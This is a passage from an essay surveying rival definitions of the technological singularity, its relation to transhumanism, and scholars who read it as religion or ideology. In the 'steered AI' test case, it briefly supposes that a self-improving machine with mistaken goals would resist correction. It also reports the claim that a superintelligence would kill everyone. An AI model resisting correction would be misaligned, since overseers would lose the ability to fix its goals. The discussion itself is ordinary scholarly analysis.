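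Most of the models concern economic or technological growth. Sandberg found a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and thought this might be the field's most important and hardest problem. Such a model would need some way to bound what superhuman minds can do. The 2025 estimate of whether a software feedback loop would accelerate, described earlier, is a partial answer because it measures research effort and software performance without modeling the minds themselves.

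### Event or period, machine or posthuman

In 2012, the computer scientist Amnon Eden and three co-authors introduced *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays whose contributors disagreed about what sort of thing the singularity was. Some meant an event that might take a few hours, and others a period of years. Some expected intelligent machines, and others posthumans. Eden and his colleagues wrote that this lack of consensus "casts doubt whether the notion of singularity is at all coherent".

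They did find acceleration and discontinuity in every account, and made the two together the necessary and sufficient condition for treating a manuscript as a work about the singularity. That is a sensible rule for editors, but it identifies a body of writing and does not define what would count as a singularity in the world. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) described the singularity itself as acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The earlier chapter had left out superintelligence because its authors took it to be implied.

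Discontinuity is the hardest of the three to define. Eden describes it as both a turning point in human history and an event horizon past which people cannot foresee events. He says it could last anywhere from hours to decades, but a break that takes decades is hard to tell from rapid change.

Eden thinks the first thing to ask is whether a speaker means artificial intelligence or the amplification of human intelligence by "the singularity". People usually imagine artificial intelligence as a threat to humanity's existence and amplification as an escape from disease and ageing. Journalists who confuse the two make experts seem to give opposite verdicts on the same event.

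The choice between event and period is less troublesome, because a writer can use "singularity" for both. In *I’ve Started Saying “The Singularity” Without Irony*, the blogger kmoptimal (2026) uses the word for both the general process of becoming a civilisation directed by AI and the exact point at which AIs do more of the world's important thinking than humans. The blogger thinks the process is in its early stages and the point is still ahead.

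### Combining the claims and separating them

The British futurist David Wood prefers a single definition that includes everything important. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he defines the Singularity as a radical break without precedent in human history. AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans must trigger the break, which must last at most about a decade and have an outcome that is practically impossible to foresee.

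Wood distinguishes this from looser uses of the word, such as that of Singularity University, which teaches courses on fast-improving technologies. He writes that the word there means little more than the disruption of an industry, as when digital photography replaced film. He also rejects the popular idea that the singularity is the moment when an AI becomes self-aware, since a very capable machine could transform the world without feelings.

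Wood gives two different reasons why nobody could foresee the outcome. Vinge's is that superintelligent beings would have ideas and intentions beyond our understanding. The other comes from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who in 1873 described "singular points" at which an influence too small to notice decides a major event, such as the spark that sets a forest on fire. A more intelligent observer would have an advantage with the first problem, but might be almost as helpless as we are with the second.

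In the exchange *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More distinguishes three versions of the singularity. The first is a wall beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future. In the second, superintelligent AI follows immediately from human-level AI and leaves humans with no guaranteed place. The third, which More expected, is a "surge" that carries people from the human to the posthuman condition. It would be very fast by historical standards, but people could pass through it in stages and at different times.

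Kurzweil replied that a wall implies an infinite rate of change, while a surge is compatible with exponential growth. He was right about the surge, but a wall doesn't require an infinite rate, since forecasters have often failed to predict finite changes.

Ten years later, More still disliked the suggestion of a single event. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes his complaint that the concept is "a little bit too 'singular'" because it seems to imply that every technology takes off at the same pace. He thought a surge might slow down again, and that there might be several surges.

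More's essay "The Non-Singular Singularity", published in his newsletter *Extropic Thoughts* in August 2025, separates accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon, much as Yudkowsky had done. In a passage that one reader quoted in the comments, More asks whether people can retain accelerating change "but avoid" the other two. The question could hardly arise under Wood's definition, which requires a singularity to be unpredictable.

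### Five test cases

Imagined futures in which the usual ingredients come apart show where the definitions differ.

- **Stalled AI.** Machines learn to do all intellectual work about as well as capable humans and never get any better.
- **Fast uploads.** Human minds copied into computers run a thousand times faster than ours but are no wiser.
- **Enhanced humans.** Geneticists produce people far more intelligent than anyone alive today, and nobody builds human-level AI.
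- **Steady century.** Technology improves at a constant exponential rate for a hundred years, with no sudden break.
- **Steered AI.** An AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, but people still understand what is happening and can change its course.

None of the authors judged these exact cases. The verdicts below apply the test that each author stated.

| Definition | Stalled AI | Fast uploads | Enhanced humans | Steady century | Steered AI |
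|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: explosion of machine intelligence | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vinge: greater-than-human minds | No | Yes, weakly | Yes | If such minds appear | Yes |
| Prediction horizon, strong claim | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kurzweil (2005): machines worth a billion times all human brains | If chips suffice | If chips suffice | No | Yes | If chips suffice |
| Hanson: sudden jump in economic growth | Probably | Probably | Probably not | No | Probably |
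| More (2002): surge into a posthuman condition | No | Partly | Yes | If people become posthuman | If people become posthuman |
| Eden (2016): acceleration, discontinuity, superintelligence | No | Unclear | Probably | No | Unclear |
| Wood: all four conditions | No | No | No | No | No |

Stalled AI doesn't meet any definition that requires a mind greater than a human one, but it could still transform the economy. Sandberg describes a model of Hanson's in which machines replace human workers once the machines become cheap enough. They need not be cleverer than the workers they replace. Economic growth becomes at least ten times faster and output doubles in months, partly because factories can build machines to meet demand, while people have to grow up before they can work.

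Ray Solomonoff's model of AI research, which Sandberg also describes, makes the same point with a feedback loop. Machines with roughly human ability join the researchers who improve computers, and as computers get cheaper, the same money then buys more machine researchers. If computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, growth becomes infinite in less than five years. If spending is cut a hundredfold, this still takes only about 21 years. So even if machines never became more intelligent than people, their growing numbers could drive an explosion for as long as computers kept getting cheaper.

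Vinge and Good would classify fast uploads differently because they differ on whether speed counts as intelligence. An upload running a thousand times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking in just under nine hours. Vinge would count such a mind as weakly superhuman. Speed alone would not satisfy Good's definition, since a poet who writes the same poem a thousand times faster has not written a better one. Uploads could use the extra time to design still faster computers, but the resulting explosion would be in speed rather than intelligence.

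The case is unclear under Eden's definition because he describes superintelligence as the level at which IQ tests become meaningless. An upload would finish a timed test almost at once but still get wrong the questions that the original person couldn't have answered even with unlimited time.

Enhanced humans would count for Vinge, since better brains are one of his four routes, but not for Good, because no machine is involved. Yudkowsky's core claim covers any technology that significantly improves human intelligence, and his example is people with brain implants who design better implants. Genetic enhancement could form the same kind of loop, but a slow one. With a gain of 10% per generation and 25 years between generations, a hundredfold improvement would take more than 1,200 years. That would satisfy the core claim but not the strong one, which requires progress at the speed of transistors.

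Wood writes that his definition "dovetails" with Vinge's essay, and he lists Vinge's four routes with approval. But his definition requires AIs to be the trigger, so it excludes a world that reached superhuman intelligence through genetics alone. A looser reading of "AIs" might include a person with a computer in her brain, but it would hardly include one who only had better genes.

In the steady century, a technology that doubled every two years would be about a quadrillion times better by the end, and no date would stand out. Kurzweil's test would still produce a date, because the thirty doublings between his machines of the early 2030s and his threshold would take sixty years at that pace. Vinge would look for minds greater than ours, whether or not the pace of progress had changed when they appeared. Yudkowsky's strong claim implies that the pace must change at that point, so someone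 who holds it would doubt that such minds could exist in this future.

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson holds almost exactly the view in this case. Eden reports that Chaisson accepts acceleration and the arrival of superintelligence but denies that there will be a discontinuity. Chaisson argues that, on a cosmic scale, the next step need be no more important than earlier increases in complexity. He could therefore agree with Vinge about which machines will exist in 2100 and still reject the singularity.

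Steered AI is the outcome that Good hoped for. It could not happen under the strong claim about prediction, because people cannot steer a mind if they have no idea what it will do.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments suggests a partial answer. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. In the same way, a machine that could rewrite itself would tend to keep its original goals. People who chose those goals well could then know roughly where the machine was heading, even if they couldn't follow its reasoning. But they would have influence only at the start. If they got the goals wrong, the machine would have the same reason to resist correction, so the Gandhi argument isn't enough to show that people could keep control for years.

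None of the five cases meets all four of Wood's conditions, and steered AI fails only because people can foresee the outcome. Wood wants developers to build a "prime directive" of goodwill towards humans deep into advanced AI. The better that directive worked, the more easily people could foresee how the machine would treat them, and the less the result would resemble a Singularity as he defines it. His definition therefore fits the situation he fears better than it fits the success of his own proposal.

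### Whether the word is too confused to use

Each of the five futures would be at least a probable singularity by one definition and no singularity by another. According to Sandberg, some critics think people should avoid the term altogether. Yudkowsky, who defends the underlying ideas, also writes that "Singularity" has picked up "unsavory connotations" and tells his readers to "forget the word". He then states the issue without it, as the claim that technology will soon, on a historical scale, produce minds more intelligent than any human.

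Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise begin by saying which popular claims about the singularity they will not defend. They then discuss three other claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would quite probably follow through an intelligence explosion, and that such an explosion could be disastrous if uncontrolled and enormously beneficial if controlled. A reader can accept the first and reject the second, which is hard to do with a single claim like "the Singularity is coming".

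The ambiguity makes evidence harder to assess. In the comments on More's 2025 essay, a reader pointed out that American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020. Annual growth thus fell from about 2.1% to 1.7%, when an approaching singularity ought to raise it. An unsigned reply, apparently from More, conceded that recent decades do little to support a smooth exponential, but added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend instead.

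Both of them have a point, because the figures are evidence about only one of the two claims. As Sandberg notes, historical data can test whether change has been accelerating but probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. It is a mistake to cite rising curves as evidence for the singularity and then, once the curves flatten, say that it was always going to be a sudden break. This is easy to do without noticing because the word "singularity" is used for both claims.

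The critics are right that the word "singularity" is vague on its own, but most of the separate claims it covers are clear once named. A forecast that "the singularity will happen by 2045" has little meaning until the speaker adds a test. "The world economy will double within a year by 2045" includes one, so it is a good prediction whether or not it is likely.

Some of the claims remain imprecise even after they are named. Nobody has settled whether a much faster mind is a more intelligent one, or how abrupt a change must be to count as a break. Hanson's economic test avoids both problems, but it leaves out minds, which are what most people who talk about the singularity care about.

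## Whether transhumanism depends on a singularity

Most people who expect a singularity are broadly transhumanist, but only some transhumanists expect one. More and Vita-More make this point in *The Transhumanist Reader*, the 2013 anthology they edited, and complain that observers too often assume the whole movement is waiting for a singularity. Even if nine out of ten singularity enthusiasts want to live for centuries, most people who want to live for centuries may not be singularity enthusiasts.

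The editors are not neutral, because Max More has doubted the singularity since the 1990s. But readers can check the claim against the several statements of principles that transhumanists have written.

### The movement's own documents

| Document | Does "singularity" appear? | Role of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of Extropy (1990, last revised 2003) | Not in the seven principles | None |
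| Transhumanist Declaration (1998) | No | None |
| Transhumanist Declaration (2009 revision) | No | None |
| Transhumanist FAQ (2003 edition) | Yes, with its own entry | A conjecture on which members disagree |
| *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) | Yes, in one of nine parts | A set of models to examine |

More published the first version of the Principles three years before Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity. The seven principles in the 2003 version are perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. More uses "intelligent technology" to mean designing and managing technology sensibly as a means to a better life, not to mean AI. Perpetual progress comes closest to a forecast because it includes growth "without bound", but it describes what extropians seek, and people can seek endless improvement even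 in a world that improves by 1% a year.

Twenty-three people, including More, Bostrom and Sandberg, wrote the Transhumanist Declaration in 1998. It began by predicting, without qualification, that technology would radically change humanity. The 2009 revision is more tentative, saying that humanity stands to be "profoundly affected" and describing overcoming ageing and other limits only as a "possibility". The lightly edited version in the *Reader*, dated 2012, includes "any future artificial intellects" among the beings whose well-being matters, and uploading among the techniques people should be free to use. Neither passage predicts that such minds will exist. This version also warns that new technologies could destroy most or even all of what people value.

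In the 2003 FAQ he compiled for the World Transhumanist Association (later Humanity+), Bostrom defined the singularity as a hypothetical point at which progress becomes so fast that its curve is nearly vertical, most likely because a greater-than-human intelligence is rapidly improving itself. He wrote that some transhumanists thought a singularity likely, while others thought AI would probably never bring very sudden change.

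The *Reader* devotes three of its 42 chapters, and about an eighth of its pages, to the singularity. In the opening chapter, More concedes that transhumanism depends on "very general expectations about continued technological advance", though not on specific predictions. He mentions some people who expect a singularity and others who expect technology to advance faster in some periods and slower in others.

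These documents are better evidence of what the movement requires of its members than of what the members believe, because a declaration with 23 authors tends to leave out whatever they disagree on. Wrye Sententia, another contributor to the *Reader*, writes that many transhumanists "eagerly place their sights" on the changes a coming singularity would bring. She would rather defend cognitive liberty, the right to alter one's own mind or leave it alone, which already applies to existing drugs.

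### The singularitarians and Kurzweil's fame

One current within transhumanism made the singularity central. In 1991 Mark Plus, an extropian, coined "singularitarian" for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky's definition in "The Singularitarian Principles" (2000) was more demanding. It required a singularitarian to consider the singularity possible and good for the world, see nothing mystical in it, and work to bring it about. In 2005 Kurzweil defined a singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it implies for their own life.

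Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shows how much these meanings differ. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in 2000, he took the forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec seriously enough to be frightened and urged scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. He fits Kurzweil's definition fairly well, and arguably Plus's, but not Yudkowsky's, because he wanted to prevent what Yudkowsky's singularitarians were working towards.

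Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and at first wanted superintelligence to arrive as soon as possible. Within eight months he had begun to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be kind, and he turned to how to make one safe. From 2006 to 2012 the institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Kurzweil headlined the first one, at Stanford, but the speakers also included More and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who had published a book against human enhancement.

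Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. The school used the word "singularity" much more loosely than Yudkowsky's institute, which had worked hardest on the intelligence explosion. The school later took over the Singularity Summit, and in 2013 the institute dropped the word from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

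Yudkowsky's institute now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky is still a transhumanist and favours longer lives and more intelligent people, but he now sees the creation of superintelligence, which he once worked to hasten, as the greatest threat to those hopes.

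Most people outside the movement came across both transhumanism and the singularity through Kurzweil. The subtitle of *The Singularity Is Near* is *When Humans Transcend Biology*, which could also serve as a short description of transhumanism. In 2011 *Time* headlined an article on him "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", combining the date of the singularity with the end of death. Max More calls the idea that transhumanism essentially makes predictions a fairly understandable misconception, and he names Kurzweil as the best-known recent source of them.

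For Kurzweil, the transhumanist goal and the Singularity are nearly the same thing, because he describes the Singularity as the culmination of a merger between humans and their technology. Not all transhumanists share his view. Even the critics who coined the acronym TESCREAL, for a family of ideologies they consider closely related, gave transhumanism and singularitarianism separate letters.

### Transhumanists who expect something slower

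In his 1998 contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, More predicted a surge and said how much he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself. He argued for a surge again in June 2025 in "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", the first essay in a series on the subject.

Some of the obstacles to rapid change are economic. Firms have old equipment and business models, and More cites electricity and the personal computer as inventions that took a long time to pay off. The economic historian Paul David had described this delay with electricity. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, roughly forty years after the first power stations opened.

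The way people work together can also slow technological change. A company can buy software that pools customer information, but it will gain little if its salespeople don't trust one another enough to share their leads. Countries regulate AI differently, which makes it harder to introduce the same system everywhere. People may also distrust a new system or prefer the old one. Because of such obstacles, More expects a surge rather than a sudden break.

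The argument is convincing about established firms. It is weaker about new ones, which can organise themselves around AI from the start, as a factory built in 1925 could be laid out for electric motors. It also has little force against a company that uses its own AI to improve its next AI, because that work doesn't depend on persuading other departments or firms to adopt AI. The obstacles More cites could therefore prevent the sudden economic jump that Hanson describes without preventing the arrival of minds greater than ours. To counter Good's intelligence explosion, More needs his other argument, that human-level AI would not quickly become superintelligent without better ideas about what intelligence is.

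Max More disagrees with the singularitarians mainly about the speed of change, since his surge also ends in a posthuman condition. He can even accept a receding prediction horizon like Lorrey's, which he and Kurzweil discussed in 2002, because it involves no break in history.

A reader of More's August 2025 sequel thought that transhumanism was "essentially the answer" to the question of how to keep accelerating change while avoiding an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. The reader gave no reasons, but one could argue that if people enhanced themselves as fast as machines improved, no gap in understanding would open between them. That condition would be hard to meet because engineers can replace a chip much more easily than a brain.

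Giulio Prisco, a former manager at the European Space Agency, joined the Extropians mailing list in the late 1990s. In Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, he recalls that he loved the optimism of those years but thought the projected timelines were unrealistic. Recent AI has made him far more hopeful about rapid progress, but he belonged to the same movement before and after he changed his mind.

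In *Against Contractionism*, published in Mindplex, David Wood treats transhumanism and the singularity as two philosophies, each with a positive message worth keeping. He predicts that technology will bring either global destruction or "sustainable superabundance", depending on whether transhumanist ideas, politics and education gain influence in time. On this view, a singularity would probably go badly without transhumanism, which could itself exist without a singularity.

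### Testing the logic in both directions

A transhumanist can deny, without contradiction, that a singularity will happen. Believing that people can and should go beyond their biological limits doesn't commit someone to a view about how soon or how suddenly they will do it, or whether machines will do the research.

Sandberg's case for "morphological freedom", the right to modify one's own body, shows that some transhumanist arguments depend little on forecasts. He starts from the rights to life and to the pursuit of happiness. People have different ideas of happiness, so they need freedom to pursue it, and that freedom would mean little if others controlled their bodies. If someone's happiness requires a bodily change, whether dyed hair or a change of sex, then freedom includes the right to make it. This is a negative right, which forbids interference but obliges nobody to help. Critics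 can dispute several of these steps, but none of them depends on technology continuing to improve.

In *Hyperagency and Hope*, a 2009 conference abstract, More places an "imperative" to overcome unchosen limits on lifespan, thought and emotion at the centre of transhumanism. If a predicted date for the singularity passed without one, that would not refute the imperative. Proof that the goal was unattainable would make it pointless, though, which is why transhumanists insist that the goal is possible as well as desirable. Someone certain that medicine would never add another year to human life could regret it, but would have trouble calling herself a transhumanist.

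A person can also expect a singularity and reject transhumanism without contradiction, and Joy came close to this position. More and Vita-More mention Moravec as another possible case, since he sometimes seems to expect machines to leave humans far behind and isn't troubled by it. They would call this view a kind of posthumanism, because the humans in his future don't improve.

If transhumanists made people far more intelligent than anyone alive today, even if it took three hundred years, technology would have created greater-than-human minds, which Vinge called the essence of the Singularity. Transhumanists who hope for such minds can deny that they will come suddenly or that life among them is unforeseeable, but fulfilling that hope would still bring about a singularity in this minimal sense.

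Not every transhumanist goal has this consequence. In his essay in the *Reader*, Bostrom counts a being as posthuman if at least one general capacity (healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion) greatly exceeds anything a present human could reach. A woman of ordinary intelligence who was in excellent health at 400 would qualify, and a world full of such people might contain no superhuman mind.

The histories of the two ideas are much harder to separate. Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality*, the book that launched cryonics, appeared in 1964, a year before Good's paper. More credits advocates of life extension with a "central and persistent part" in forming the movement, but he also calls the interest in superhuman intelligence a "central and persistent concern". His website biography, *Strategic Philosopher*, lists the Singularity among the Extropy Institute's subjects, along with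 longevity, AI and Bitcoin. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Finney argued about the Singularity on the Extropians list.

The singularity has probably brought transhumanism much of its publicity and many of its recruits, but transhumanism does not logically depend on the idea being true. Similarly, chemists learned a good deal from the alchemists, whom More counts among the forerunners of transhumanism, but could give up the Philosopher's Stone without harming chemistry.

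### Longer lives without superintelligence

The biomedical researcher Aubrey de Grey, another contributor to the *Reader*, regards ageing as damage that builds up in the body and wants doctors to repair it periodically. The first repairs would not have to be very good, because if they gave a sixty-year-old twenty more healthy years, researchers would have twenty years to improve them. De Grey uses the term "longevity escape velocity" for medical progress fast enough to add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year.

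In 2008 Aubrey de Grey named the point at which medicine improves fast enough to stay ahead of ageing the "Methuselarity" and compared it with the singularity. He argued that after that point the rate of improvement needed to stay ahead would fall, whereas a singularity driven by self-improving machines involves progress that keeps speeding up.

A simple model shows what his idea requires. Each year uses up one year of a person's remaining life expectancy, and medical progress adds some back, starting at three months a year. A person "escapes" if their remaining life expectancy never falls to zero.

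| Medical progress | Person with 20 years left | Person with 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 months a year, always | Dies after about 27 years | Dies after 80 years |
| Yearly gain doubles every 30 years | Dies after about 32 years | Escapes |
| Yearly gain doubles every 10 years | Escapes | Escapes |

This model does not require anyone to be more intelligent than a present-day doctor. The last two rows assume that medical progress accelerates, but there is only limited historical evidence for this. Life expectancy at birth in the world's longest-lived country rose by about three months a year from 1840 to 2000, but the rise was steady, as in the first row, and much of it came from fewer children dying. Thorstad's figures on the falling yield of drug research offer even weaker support for acceleration.

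### The case that the dependence is real

In the middle row, medicine advances at the same rate for both people, but only the younger one escapes ageing. This is the best argument that transhumanism does depend on a singularity, because many transhumanists want ageing to be stopped within their own lifetimes, which gives them a deadline.

Kurzweil was 57 when *The Singularity Is Near* came out and would be 97 in 2045, and he planned his life around this deadline. In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), he and the physician Terry Grossman described three "bridges". Diet, exercise and present-day medicine would keep readers alive until biotechnology could slow their ageing. Biotechnology would then keep them alive until tiny robots and AI could maintain their bodies indefinitely.

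Kurzweil hopes for much more than a long life. He wants to use AI to re-create his father, who died in 1970, from the papers and memories his father left behind. Suppose that uploading a human mind would take three hundred years of research at the present pace. Someone with forty years left would live to see it only if research ran at least seven and a half times as fast on average. The 20,000 years of progress that Kurzweil, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, expects from this century would be more than enough. Without that acceleration, or something like it, the person would almost certainly die before uploading became possible.

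Other transhumanists have made the same connection. In the 1998 *Comments*, the Australian writer Damien Broderick imagined people after the singularity rewriting their DNA and escaping death with the guidance of "wonderful augmented minds". Bostrom argued in the same collection that even with mature nanotechnology, the design problems for complex medical instruments would be "huge" without a superintelligence to solve them. But he thought the delay before nanotechnology could make most things would be only "several years", which would seldom affect whether someone lived long enough to benefit.

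The argument shows that certain people's hopes depend on fast research, but fast research may not need superhuman minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that large numbers of AI researchers no more able than good human ones might provide a tenfold acceleration. Even superhuman minds might not arrive at proven treatments in time to help these people. To show that a treatment lets people live to 150, doctors have to wait for patients to reach that age, unless they find early signs in the body that reliably predict it.

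Cryonics is the movement's own way of allowing more time for the necessary research, since a body stored in liquid nitrogen might wait two hundred years for it instead of forty. When the *Reader* appeared, More was head of Alcor, the best-known cryonics organisation, which may help to explain why a slow surge worries him less than it would worry Kurzweil. Nobody has yet revived a frozen human being, and nobody knows whether the process preserves enough of the brain to make revival possible. People who accept that risk no longer need progress to be fast, but they do need someone to keep replenishing the nitrogen for as long as they are stored.

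## Scholars who read the singularity as religion or ideology

Kurzweil hopes that technology will save him from death and bring back his father. Jews and Christians have awaited the defeat of death and the resurrection of the dead for about two thousand years, so scholars of religion naturally took an interest in him. Other scholars trace the singularity to cybernetics, Silicon Valley or eugenics. These accounts are often presented as criticisms of "the singularity" in general, but each fits some definitions much better than others.

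### Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic texts

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, made the most detailed comparison with religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he lists three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books about robots and AI, especially those by Moravec and Kurzweil.

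Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compares these books with ancient texts such as 4 Ezra, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. In the ancient texts, good people suffer under evil powers until God defeats those powers and gives the faithful angelic bodies in a new kingdom. In Moravec and Kurzweil, the oppressor is the human body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. Evolution takes God's place, cyberspace is the new kingdom, and people enter it by uploading their minds. Both men expect future minds to "resurrect" the dead by simulating them. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that the order of events is similar. Technology brings an earthly paradise before machine life replaces biological life, much as Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction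 and the New Jerusalem.

In this comparison, the singularity is a time when machines rapidly surpass human intelligence and people become able to upload their minds. This definition fits Moravec's forecast and Kurzweil's merger, but Geraci notes that some of the authors he studies differ. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

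Geraci's comparison rests mostly on uploading and the end of death, so it fits Good poorly. Good's argument is about what a machine could design, and it doesn't require a mind that can leave its body or a new home for humanity. He did write that human survival depended on building the machine, which sounds a little like a promise of salvation, but his argument works just as well without it. Hanson's version, a jump in the economy's growth rate, resembles scripture even less.

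Geraci also claims that these beliefs are "the result of" pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic ones. Similarities between texts can't prove this, because people who don't want to die might invent similar remedies independently. He supports the claim by contrasting the United States with Japan, where Shinto attributes spiritual power to made objects as well as natural ones. Priests there held rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci warns that Mori's remark means less than it seems to, since in Mori's Buddhism everything has the Buddha-nature. The contrast suggests that religious surroundings affect how people receive robots, but the two countries differ in many other ways, so comparing only these two can't isolate the effect of religion.

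Whether transhumanism is itself a religion depends mostly on how religion is defined. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily fits this definition, but so would much moral philosophy. Geraci doesn't use "religion" as an insult. He praises the "intellectual honesty" of authors who are open about their spiritual aims, and he notes that Kurzweil calls his own work a "spiritual quest".

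Geraci has stronger evidence that the idea has spread. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of these books, though he recruited through hobbyist websites, which probably attracted the most enthusiastic people. In 2007 a report by the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress discussed the singularity and cited Kurzweil. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine with a circulation of more than 385,000, devoted a special report to it, although most of the contributors were sceptical. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on Singularity University's first graduate programme. Yet when Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him they had never discussed these ideas.

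None of this shows that the religious pattern made the idea popular. Readers may have liked the promise of immortality or been impressed by the charts of computer prices, and someone would have to ask them to find out which.

### Hughes and the varieties of millennialism

James Hughes is a sociologist and transhumanist who helped run the World Transhumanist Association. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008), he defines millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced with a perfect one, and that a redeemer will defeat evil and raise up the righteous. He finds it across Europe, India and China, and also in secular movements, including revolutionary socialism and fascism.

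A later history, *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012), adds a Buddhist text in which people live for 80,000 years under a coming Buddha. It also covers Enlightenment writers, such as Condorcet and William Godwin, who expected reason to conquer death. This wider history weakens Geraci's causal claim. If the same hopes appeared in so many places, an American engineer could have arrived at them without Revelation. Geraci could answer that the engineer still lives in a country where 41% of people expected Jesus to return by 2050, according to a 2010 poll that Hughes cites. Hughes writes that most singularitarians expect the singularity by the same year, but only a minority of transhumanists do.

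Hughes defines the singularity as the point when greater-than-human machine intelligence begins rapidly improving itself and human-directed history ends. He attributes this definition to Vinge, but it is closer to Good's intelligence explosion, since Vinge also allowed that enhanced humans could bring about the singularity. Hughes then distinguishes several versions by what happens to people afterwards.

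Kurzweil expects nearly everyone to benefit. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis expects runaway machines to cause a catastrophe. In Moravec's version, some people are "left behind", a phrase Christians use for those who remain on Earth when believers rise to heaven in the Rapture. Some uploaded humans may travel to the stars with the machines, while anyone who stays on Earth and fails to keep up is "likely to be eaten" for their matter and energy. The fourth version, which Hughes calls "messianic", is the plan Yudkowsky's institute had in 2012 to build a friendly superintelligence that would protect humanity from the unfriendly kind. Hughes considered this magical thinking. The description no longer fits Yudkowsky, who now wants nobody to build such a machine.

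Defenders of the singularity often reply that many who write about it expect disaster, with no rescue, but critics have extended the religious reading to these writers too. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) applies it to "doomers", people who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* describes Kurzweil as prophesying "the Rapture of the Nerds" and Yudkowsky as fearing a day of judgment. But Yudkowsky's forecast involves no judgment, since the machine kills people regardless of how they have lived, and no better world follows. His forecast therefore doesn't meet Hughes's own definition of millennialism, which requires both a perfect world and a redeemer. If "apocalyptic" covers every forecast of enormous change, good or bad, it also covers a physicist's warning about nuclear war.

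Hughes quotes a longer reply from Wikipedia, which he presumes a singularitarian wrote. It accepts some similarities between the singularity and the Rapture but lists crucial differences, including that the singularity's outcome is uncertain and depends on human action, that insiders have no special privileges, and that belief rests on evidence. Hughes answers that most singularitarians treat technological progress as beyond human control. Kurzweil, for instance, insists that the trends he describes continued straight through wars, plagues and depressions.

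Each side is right about different thinkers. Kurzweil comes close to treating the singularity as inevitable, and Moravec's description of humans left behind suggests that insiders have privileges. But Chalmers thought a human decision not to proceed was the most likely thing to prevent the singularity, and Yudkowsky is asking governments to make that decision.

CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a reference work on millenarian movements, suggests that the optimistic view of the singularity is a form of postmillennialism, the belief that people create the golden age themselves. In premillennialism, the golden age comes from outside, usually after a disaster. Kurzweil's position combines the two a little oddly, because people build everything themselves but apparently could not choose to stop.

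Hughes did not want to dismiss these hopes and fears. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008), a summary of his essay by a Mormon admirer, lists four habits he warned against: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and exclusive messianism. Optimism makes people underrate a danger, and pessimism makes them overrate it. Passivity stops them from acting, and messianism persuades a small group that only it can act. Looking for these habits in an author is probably the most practical use of the comparison with religion, because it doesn't require first deciding whether a singularity will happen.

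Some religious transhumanists have welcomed the comparison with religion. In 2006 the Mormon Transhumanist Association, one of the movement's largest groups, published a list of parallels that included one between the Mormon Millennium and the singularity. But religious transhumanists are not typical of the movement. In Hughes's 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, more than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention.

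Hughes is partly describing his opponents when he calls the singularitarians escapist. He belongs to the movement's left wing, which by his account lost control of the association's board in 2009 to an alliance of libertarians and singularitarians. Still, partisanship alone does not easily explain his surveys, and he distinguishes between the versions more carefully than most outsiders do.

### Farman and the mind as information

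The anthropologist Abou Farman has studied cryonics and transhumanist ideas of what a person is. In the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism*, Farman (2022) objects that the religious reading fails to account for the new technologies, philosophies and kinds of self that transhumanism produces. He looks for the source of transhumanist ideas in cybernetics, the post-war study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and changes its behaviour in response. Cybernetics described animals, people and machines in the same terms.

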